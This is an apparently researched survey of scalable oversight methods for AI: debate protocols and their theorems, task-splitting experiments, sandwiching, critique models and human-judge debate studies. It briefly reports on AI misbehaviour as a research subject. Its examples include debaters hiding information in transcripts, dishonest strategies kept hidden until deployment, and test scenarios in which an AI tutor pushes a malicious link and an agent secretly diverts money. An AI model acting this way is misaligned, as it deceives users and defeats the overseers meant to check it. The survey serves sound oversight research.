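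Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed studying how far a judge can depart from an ideal before the wrong side starts to win. One such judge reasons correctly from each piece of evidence but starts with a biased view of the world. They expected debaters to exploit less systematic flaws too. A debater might find the human equivalent of a software bug, or offer a bribe or make a threat, which works if the judge believes it, even if the debater could never carry it out. A stronger Go player can win from a worse position, and they expected the same in debate, so arguing for the truth may not be enough to beat a more skilful opponent.

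Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many judges vote. Voudouris and colleagues made this point about juries for AI debate in 2026, arguing that more diverse juries might resist systematic errors that otherwise let a dishonest debater win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports this argument with experiments on model judges given true or false beliefs beforehand. When most copies of one model held the same false belief, voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from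 58 to 64 per cent.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate left open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that a small number of wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what a system learns, so a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time does not automatically produce a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. It also identifies cases in which a learner with access to a judge would do better to use the judge in some way other than an adversarial debate. Neither result shows that human errors would be this damaging in practice.

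### What the guarantee now covers

| Protocol | Honest debaters | What the argument must be like | Form of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate of 2018 | Unlimited power | Any PSPACE question with a suitable judge | The truth wins under optimal play |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Limited power, against an unlimited liar | Written out in full, in steps people can check | Holds for each question, with high probability after repetition |
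| Prover-estimator debate | Limited power; Bob needs more than Alice | Stable, with few subclaims per round and answers Alice knows | Correct on nearly all questions at equilibrium |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | Limited power | Stable, with answers Alice knows | Holds for each question; honesty is a dominant strategy |

The PSPACE theorem is still true, but it no longer gives much reason to trust debates between language models, because the models have limited computational power and their debates can become obfuscated. Narrower theorems about different protocols have replaced it. Li and colleagues' lower bound suggests that the theorems will remain narrower as long as theorists treat human judgment as a black box.

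The simple 2018 debate game has no comparable guarantee for debaters that could actually exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) observed that much experimental work had used symmetric debaters, which differ only in who speaks first. Results from such experiments are evidence about that format, and they neither confirm nor refute the theorems on prover-estimator debate.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published by the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that debate would solve outer alignment if researchers could add guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Outer alignment means that the reward used in training favours the behaviour people want, but it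 doesn't guarantee that the trained system behaves that way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds convergence to the list of assumptions, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the case also depends on assumptions about deployment.

| Premise | Mathematical or empirical | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the debate reward true answers | Mathematical | Proved for the protocols above, under their conditions |
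| Obfuscated arguments do not win | Both | Proved for prover-estimator debate; it is an empirical matter how many important questions have stable arguments |
| Human input is good enough | Empirical | The theorems assume it, and the theory of judge error shows why it matters |
| Training converges to the equilibrium | Mostly empirical | The theorems describe the equilibrium, without showing that ordinary training reaches it |
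| The system explores enough during training | Empirical unless someone proves a guarantee | None of the theorems above supplies one |
| Honest behaviour continues in deployment | Empirical | Outside the scope of the debate theorems |

Exploration matters because verdicts can shape only what a system tries during training. They cannot reinforce the best honest argument if the system never makes it, or discourage a dishonest strategy that the system never reveals in training but could use later.

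The mathematics therefore supports the first premise and part of the second. Irving co-wrote both the safety case and the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, which says that the safety case sketch "has a lot more holes to fill". The paper singles out systematic errors in human input and the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims. Hiding information this way could be a problem even between honest debaters. "When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate" argues that a debater can follow the rules, make only honest statements and still use the transcript to disclose information it should have kept private.

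## Experiments in splitting tasks, first with people and then with language models

Iterated amplification and several of the debate protocols with proofs depend on splitting hard questions into easier ones. The factored cognition hypothesis is that many workers can do difficult thinking together even if each sees only a small piece of the problem. Christiano and colleagues relied on this idea in 2018, but they could not test it with their puzzles, because a program made every split correctly. Researchers can test it without any AI by having people stand in for the model's copies.

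### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018), a nonprofit research organization, ran two series of such experiments. One series consisted of seven hour-long online sessions with seven to ten participants each. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A participant opened a workspace with one question and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or write subquestions for other participants.

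One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few in the time they had. Ought thought that participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made the work frantic and needlessly hard, and became more optimistic about limiting how much text could go in and out of each workspace. A 400-character reading limit, for example, keeps a worker from seeing the whole problem even with plenty of time.

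The other series used mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, solving four of them. The low success rate is hard to interpret because 15 of the puzzles received fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work. Some participants also could not have solved the puzzles alone, and Ought had no comparison group of people working without interruption. Ought called both series exploratory and judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

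In 2019 Ought switched from having groups produce answers to having them evaluate answers. Two experts read a whole text, and one argued for a wrong answer. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to work out which expert was honest, and could pass subquestions to other judges with the same limit. In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought reported that it had not yet shown that this worked reliably and that good strategies did not emerge without guidance.

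The most carefully measured experiment came in January 2020. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. In debate as Irving and colleagues described it, by contrast, a single judge sees the entire exchange.

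| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so the result depended on how Ought combined them, and Ought chose the best rule for each row after seeing the data. Under two other rules, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell to 59 and 55 per cent, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false. Ought called the method "brittle", even for arguments of only a few steps.

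The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would realize that the reviewer was being rude about adults, one of whom had finished college. But the evidence was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim. In other cases, a reviewer's praise for a film built up over a whole paragraph, and no single sentence expressed it. The judges couldn't see this either, however carefully they read, because each saw only their own piece.

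Ought proposed larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words as remedies, but later changed direction.

### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI tried splitting a much larger task, with a language model doing most of the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time. It therefore summarized short sections of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

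1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many of its summaries of earlier passages as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
4. The same thing happens at the next levels until one summary covers the whole book, usually three levels above the passages.

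The labelers who supervised the model had not read the books. At each step they read the model's input, which was either a passage or a set of joined summaries, together with summaries of what came before. They then wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two from the model. They were told to look for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and higher up the tree also for larger themes instead of lists of events. Wu and colleagues estimated that supervision by people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

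The model first learned to imitate summaries written by the labelers. It was then trained further on their choices between two summaries, using a reward model and reinforcement learning, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues. Choosing between two summaries took labelers about a third as long as writing one. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 choices did better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

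Training began with summaries of each book's opening passages, moved on to the first summary that combined them, and then covered the whole tree. A model trained only up to that first combined summary could summarize entire books about as well as one trained on the full tree, so the method worked well beyond what the labelers had supervised directly.

Wu and colleagues evaluated summaries of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. They paid two labelers to read each book, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

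Part of the trouble was that the model had limited context at each step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model summarized this as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also pointed to mystery novels, where a detail may matter only 200 pages later, and to love or resentment that builds up through small signs, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary.

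The labelers could not repair such losses because Wu and colleagues had told them to judge each summary only against its immediate input. If a lower-level summary invented a marriage proposal, a labeler one level up would favor a summary that repeated it. Whole-book summaries were indeed rated much lower than any individual step. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers check the original text when something looked wrong, but the model could not have read enough text to do the same.

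Wu and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They kept the idea that a model's answers to small tasks can help people supervise larger ones, and they trained in repeated rounds without a reference summary of the whole book. But no person decided how to split a book, so the study didn't need the human predictor H' and didn't test whether people can find good subquestions.

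They also left out the last part of distillation, training a model to summarize a book in one step. This would have required a model that could read a whole book at once, and it would have saved little computation because most of it went into the 200 passages. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the first obstacle is gone.

People could do the task themselves, though slowly, so the result could be measured. The study therefore shows that human effort can be saved, but not that people can supervise something no human could judge.

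### Supervising a model's reasoning step by step

Splitting a task can also make a model's work easier to inspect. For *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought wrote programs that answer a question through many separate calls to a language model, each doing one small job. When the final answer is wrong, a person looks through the record of calls, finds the one that failed, and improves that step by splitting it further or supplying more context.

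On questions about scientific papers, this method raised accuracy from 25 to 65 per cent for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53 to 70 per cent for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent on a set of questions about language-processing research. The person supervises the process and does not need to be able to produce the final answer. But someone still has to know which final answers are wrong to know where to look, and nobody would know that for tasks beyond human judgment.

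A record of steps is useful only if the steps led to the answer. Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, but this text may only justify an answer the model had already reached. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting questions makes the written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to the process that produced the answer. In the strictest version, the model breaks a question into subquestions, answers each one in a separate context without seeing the original question, and combines the results.

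Researchers cut the model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relied on that reasoning. They also added misleading hints to the prompt and measured how much these swayed the model. By these measures, answering subquestions in isolation was considerably more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought, though somewhat less accurate.

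Isolation makes it harder for the model to slant a subanswer towards a conclusion it has already reached, because the copy giving the subanswer isn't shown what the conclusion is about. Isolation also hid the dance from the model reading *Pride and Prejudice*. It therefore improves honesty in one respect but removes context, and how much this matters depends on the task.

### When the split loses the question

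The loss was greatest on a task close to the purpose of scalable oversight. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for ways people and a model could judge better together than either could alone. In one method, subtask delegation, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. Subtasks with a confidence below 0.8 went to people recruited online. The model then combined all the subanswers into a final answer.

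Xu and colleagues tried this on questions where the model was least confident. The table shows the number of correct answers on the 122 questions they kept for testing. Each human answer is the majority answer of about three people.

| Type of question | Questions | People unaided | Subtask delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Reading comprehension on long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
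| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Delegation helped with factual questions, where each fact can be looked up separately and then combined. Nearly half of the subtasks for these questions went to people, who could search the web. With long stories, the model passed only 0.5 per cent of subtasks to people and did no better than it had alone, so the apparent benefit over unaided people came from letting the model do the reading. Xu and colleagues wrote that delegation improved human accuracy on these difficult questions, but in their totals the number of correct answers fell from 43 to 36.

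The deception questions used conversations and work records in which an AI assistant did or did not pursue a hidden aim. The question was always whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. With delegation, all 17 answers were wrong.

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another record, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person. The subtasks covered the subject matter, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was misbehaving.

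Seventeen questions is a small sample, but the result is hard to attribute to bad luck, because random yes-or-no guesses would get about half of them right. It is more likely that the final answers did not address the questions at all than that people considered them and judged badly.

The rule for calling in people made this worse. On a larger set of 306 deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that consults people only when the model's confidence is low will not consult them about deception that the model missed with high confidence. Letting the model under suspicion, or one like it, also determine which questions its supervisor sees is a serious weakness for oversight.

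Xu and colleagues suggested telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour instead of the topic. Several of them worked on a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which revised the method. The model, now Google's Gemini, had to state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask related to it. People could edit the model's suggested answers, and they reviewed the final response. The study used 3,957 questions from eight sets, on topics including deception, unsafe actions, bias and factual knowledge.

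Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5 per cent for groups of three unaided people to 64.5 per cent for groups with subtasks. But the gain came entirely from questions that Gemini answered correctly on its own. On questions Gemini got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Groups with subtasks recognized 84.9 per cent of detailed unsafe plans for household robots and similar agents, compared with 89.7 per cent for unaided groups.

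Participants often contributed little of their own. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96 per cent of the subtask answers in advance, so participants mostly read through its work. Each condition had different participants, and Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had been assigned at random, so the method may not account for all of the difference. Still, a supervisor who agrees with more of the model's wrong answers is less useful, even if the average score goes up.

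### Dividing supervision by specialty or by decision

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) divide the supervision among specialists instead of splitting the question. When a problem spans several fields, there may be no specialist who knows the answer, but each may be able to rule something out. A cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart condition.

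Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, one for each of four specialists. For every case, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the diagnosis from that person's field is correct. If the specialist says no, one option is gone. A wrong answer from the AI system must be one of three wrong options, so the specialist will have ruled out that particular option about a third of the time. If the system chooses a ruled-out option in 10 per cent of cases, its true error rate is about 30 per cent and its accuracy about 70 per cent. With K options and a share q of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, the estimate is

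accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

This requires more labels, because ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one. In the example, it takes nearly four such labels to match the precision of one full answer. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and reported that this improved the agents' performance.

The method assumes that the options follow the boundaries between specialties and that a specialist's "no" is reliable. It estimates how often a system is right but doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. It also needs a list of options, and a research plan or a large piece of software doesn't come with one.

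For open-ended work of that kind, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, move the supervision to before the work begins. Someone who asks an AI system for a recipe-sharing website may want many things from it but not know enough to specify them. The researchers' system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user about each one. The user can choose or rank options, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". After each branch the system revises the rest of the tree, and at the end it writes a document listing what the website should do.

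Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 website projects. A second language model was told what the website should be like and played the user, and a third scored how many of the intended requirements appeared in the final document.

| Model writing the document | No questions asked | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
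| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54 per cent is Gemini's gain over free conversation. But Gemini did worse with free conversation than when it asked nothing, and its gain over asking nothing is 19 per cent. Claude's gain over that same baseline is under 4 per cent. Most of the evidence comes from a simulated user, which never gets bored or changes its mind, though they also ran a smaller test with people.

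In this method the user contributes preferences, which nobody else can supply, and the model contributes the technical knowledge. People therefore don't have to judge work they don't understand, but they also can't tell from the tree whether the model then does what the document describes.

### Helping a supervisor and surpassing every supervisor

All of these studies are evidence about whether splitting a task can help a supervisor. Iterated amplification depends on a stronger claim, that repeated splitting and retraining can produce a better system than any supervisor could train directly. People often treat evidence about either claim as evidence about both.

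A single useful split shows only that a person does better with helpers. For amplification to continue, the combined answers must also be better than the model's own, training must preserve most of that improvement, and the retrained model must make the next round better again. On long stories, Xu and colleagues' combined answers were better than unaided people's but no better than the model's, so the model would have gained nothing from training on them.

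Errors also accumulate across steps. EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66 per cent of the time when it worked through the steps separately and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. Splitting helped at every depth, but if a model had been trained on all the step-by-step answers to the three-level problems, about five in six of its training examples would have been wrong.

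Wu and colleagues came closest to running the whole loop on a realistic task, and they ran into similar trouble. Each round of training changed the model's summaries, so at steps higher up the tree it received inputs unlike those it had been trained on. The last large model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. They were not certain why, but thought a better order of training might help.

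These experiments don't refute the stronger claim, because nobody in them ran the loop for many rounds with people choosing the splits. The forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* points out that Ought wanted pieces that a person could finish quickly, which amplification does not require. A person with a day to think and helpers that can already write a competent report might split a problem very differently from a stranger with 90 seconds.

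## Experiments with human judges

In debate, a single judge hears both sides and decides the whole question, whereas each judge in Ought's experiments saw one piece of an argument. Debate therefore depends on whether people judge better after hearing the arguments than they would alone. Testing this is awkward because experimenters need to know the right answers to score the judges, but debate is meant for questions that no supervisor can answer unaided.

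### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed an experimental design that became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model could do better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get the model to do the task as well as the experts would, without the experts' help. The experts only mark the results at the end.

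Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, but by default it continued a conversation as a random internet user might. The challenge would be to get people with no medical training to draw consistently good advice from it without asking a doctor. Cotra saw this as practice for when models outperform everyone. If the same techniques worked in many fields and for people of differing ability, there would be no particular reason for them to fail once a model moved from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them.

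That extrapolation is the weak point of the design, since no sandwiching experiment can test it. Cotra also conceded that the work might not help with a model that behaves well in training and turns against its users later. One reader pointed out that business owners have faced the same problem for centuries when they hire lawyers to write contracts, and doubted that they had found a good solution. Another suggested that an easy way to create non-experts is to give people who could do the task too little time, or to withhold some of the facts from them. Most of the later experiments did one or the other.

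Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could talk to a 52-billion-parameter chat model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, which consists of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

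| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, largely because participants cross-examined the model. They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, or asked for quotations they could look up in the story. They came to trust the model on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and longer chains of reasoning.

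The figures rest on four people per task. Each group started with five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each who scored too well alone (84 and 89 per cent) to count as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, although nobody could tell them in the situation the experiment imitates. Using the model raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, turning slight underconfidence into overconfidence. The weighted vote was right 81 per cent of the time when its confidence reached the maximum of 99 per cent.

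### A critique as the shortest debate

Bowman's participants had to spot the model's mistakes themselves. A second model can help by pointing out flaws. Such a critique is the shortest possible debate, in which one side answers, the other replies once, and a person decides.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries by imitating examples. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries written by models and by people, including summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading. These misleading summaries are the case closest to debate, because their writers are trying to deceive the judge.

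Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. On most tasks they were also better at criticizing their own output, even though that output was harder to criticize. This is encouraging, since critiques remain useful only as long as the critic improves along with the writer. But Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could write answers, recognize flaws in them and explain those flaws. The results suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that never appears in their critiques and so cannot help a judge.

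Two years later, another OpenAI team used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to critique computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). When the code contained errors a language model had made in ordinary use, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks involved no code.

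The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. A reviewer who believes such a report will reject correct code that they might have accepted without help. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. A full debate also lets the side that wrote the code rebut a false report, which a reviewer given only a single critique has to notice without that help.

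### Two null results

The first experiments to give people arguments for both sides were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), fourteen professional writers read stories from the QuALITY dataset. For each question, one writer defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one, each using at most 500 characters and one to three short supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

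The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers and could consult the story but not read it all in that time. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer, accuracy was 63 to 70 per cent for judges who saw only the story, 72 to 74 per cent for those who also saw quotations from both sides, and 68 to 72 per cent for those who saw the arguments as well. Quotations therefore improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

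Parrish and colleagues thought rebuttals might help, since each writer had worked without seeing the other's case. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where ten new writers rebutted the existing arguments. In one story, an alien ship is carrying human captives to its masters. The false argument was that the masters were bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

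This time there were 16 judges, the better-performing half of a group of 32, and they had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 75 per cent of the time with the story and quotations, and 72 per cent of the time when they also had arguments and rebuttals. Wrong answers rose from 17 or 18 per cent to 21 per cent, and the judges abstained on the rest. The differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring so that judges scored better by abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure.

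A likely explanation is that the judges had little need of the debaters, because they could search the story themselves and already had the best quotations from both sides. Poor writing was probably not the cause, since two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10, with higher marks for those on the correct side.

### Consultancy, and debates between people

Some of the same researchers at New York University then changed several parts of the design at once. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge never saw the story. Two people who had read it argued in writing, and the judge could question them and decide when to end the debate. Software marked each genuine quotation, so a debater could not pass off an invented one as real. Nineteen people, most of them from the university's debating team, served as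 both debaters and judges.

The study also introduced consultancy, the comparison condition that most later work has used. The judge talks to a single expert, who argues for one of the two answers. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where one person also assesses one system's output. If that person cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, training rewards plausible answers even when they are false.

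Consultancy is a pessimistic baseline because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant would usually be right more often than that and isn't told to defend a falsehood. Beating consultancy therefore shows that an opponent protects the judge from an advocate who may be lying, but not that debate is better than asking a good model for its answer.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 human debates and 74 per cent of 96 human consultancies. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Michael and colleagues estimated that flaws in the questions put the ceiling at about 92.5 per cent. Debates were also a third shorter. To discourage endless questioning, judges received a score of

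log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the session. Someone who says "50 per cent" immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so by this measure judges would have done better to toss a coin than to question a consultant.

Judges made mistakes for different reasons in the two conditions. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had overlooked good evidence, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other. Michael and colleagues expected more skilful experts to make consultancy worse, because they would hide evidence better, and debate better, because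 honest debaters would miss less. But dishonest debaters would also be more skilful, and the study could not rule out dishonest strategies that its debaters never thought of.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent), whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them 40 per cent of the time. Adding an opponent helps little when judges can already tell that a consultant is defending the wrong answer.

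The conditions were not perfectly matched. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers added consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. Six of the nineteen participants were on the research team. Larger and more uniform experiments were not possible until models could debate competently.

### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset for three rounds. The judge saw only the transcript and verified quotations from the story. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the correct answers. They put the same questions to language models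 that also could not see the story.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the whole story get at least 89 per cent of such questions right, so debate made judges who had never seen it almost as accurate as readers. The model judge also improved by 28 points, but remained well below the 92.5 per cent it reached with the text. Human judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters, although one might expect questions to steer the debate towards whatever the judge was unsure about.

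Khan and colleagues also tested the prediction about skill. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of an argument and had another model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. The selection did not use the correct answers. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Persuasive ability evidently helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, as the central claim of 2018 requires. Khan and colleagues called this weak evidence about optimal play.

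This evidence is weak partly because choosing the best of a few dozen drafts puts little pressure on the judge. None of the human-judge debates described here involved training a debater on the verdicts. Training by self-play would reward whatever wins over many games, including tactics that a model never tries when it is only prompted to argue. The researchers also assigned the sides, whereas the 2018 proposal lets the debaters choose them. These experiments measure how reliable a judge's verdict would be as a reward, but not what a system would learn from pursuing that reward.

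The debaters' earlier training may have helped the honest side as well. Companies train chat models to be truthful, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by adjusting the prompts and using the most plausible wrong answers. They were unsure whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

In a further test, model judges did worse without quotations, because a liar could say anything about a story the judge had never seen. They did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish's online workers had shown the same pattern. In both studies, judges benefited mostly from the quotations, and the arguments around them, if they had any effect, helped the wrong side. This suggests that debate helped these judges mainly by supplying facts they could rely on. The contest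 between debaters was still useful, because the two opponents had to find the quotations and each had a reason to produce what the other left out.

### What a hidden text stands in for

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74%, quotations from both sides |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Five minutes | 72% | 75%, quotations from both sides |
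| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | 88% | 78%, consultancy |

Debate helped only in the studies where judges could not read the story. But the studies also differed in what they compared debate with. The later ones compared it with a single advocate, while Parrish's judges saw both sides' evidence in every condition except the barest one. Some of the apparent progress between 2022 and 2024 may therefore come from an easier comparison.

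Experimenters hide the text from the judge because a debate experiment needs a question that the debaters can answer and the judge cannot, and the experimenters must know the answer. A story that only the debaters have read meets these conditions, and if the story is fictional, the judge also has no prior knowledge to fall back on. Irving and colleagues similarly hid most of an image from the judge in 2018, and Ought used the same method with film reviews.

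But hiding a text only deprives the judge of facts, and a human supervising an AI may also lack the ability to follow the argument. Once a debater quotes the crucial line of a story, the judge understands it as well as the debater does. In a dispute about whether a large program is secure, the judge may have every line of the code and still be unable to follow the reasoning that connects them. A model may also have learned something from its training data that no single document confirms, so a debater would have nothing to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledged both limits and said that their strong and weak parties differed only in what they had access to.

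The substitution also removes the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can locate. In a story of a few thousand words, an honest debater can usually find the passage that settles the question, and the main danger is overlooking it. Michael and colleagues hoped that when an argument became too complicated, judges would at least be unsure instead of confidently wrong, but their judges were overconfident when they were more than 90 per cent certain.

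### Judges who already have an opinion

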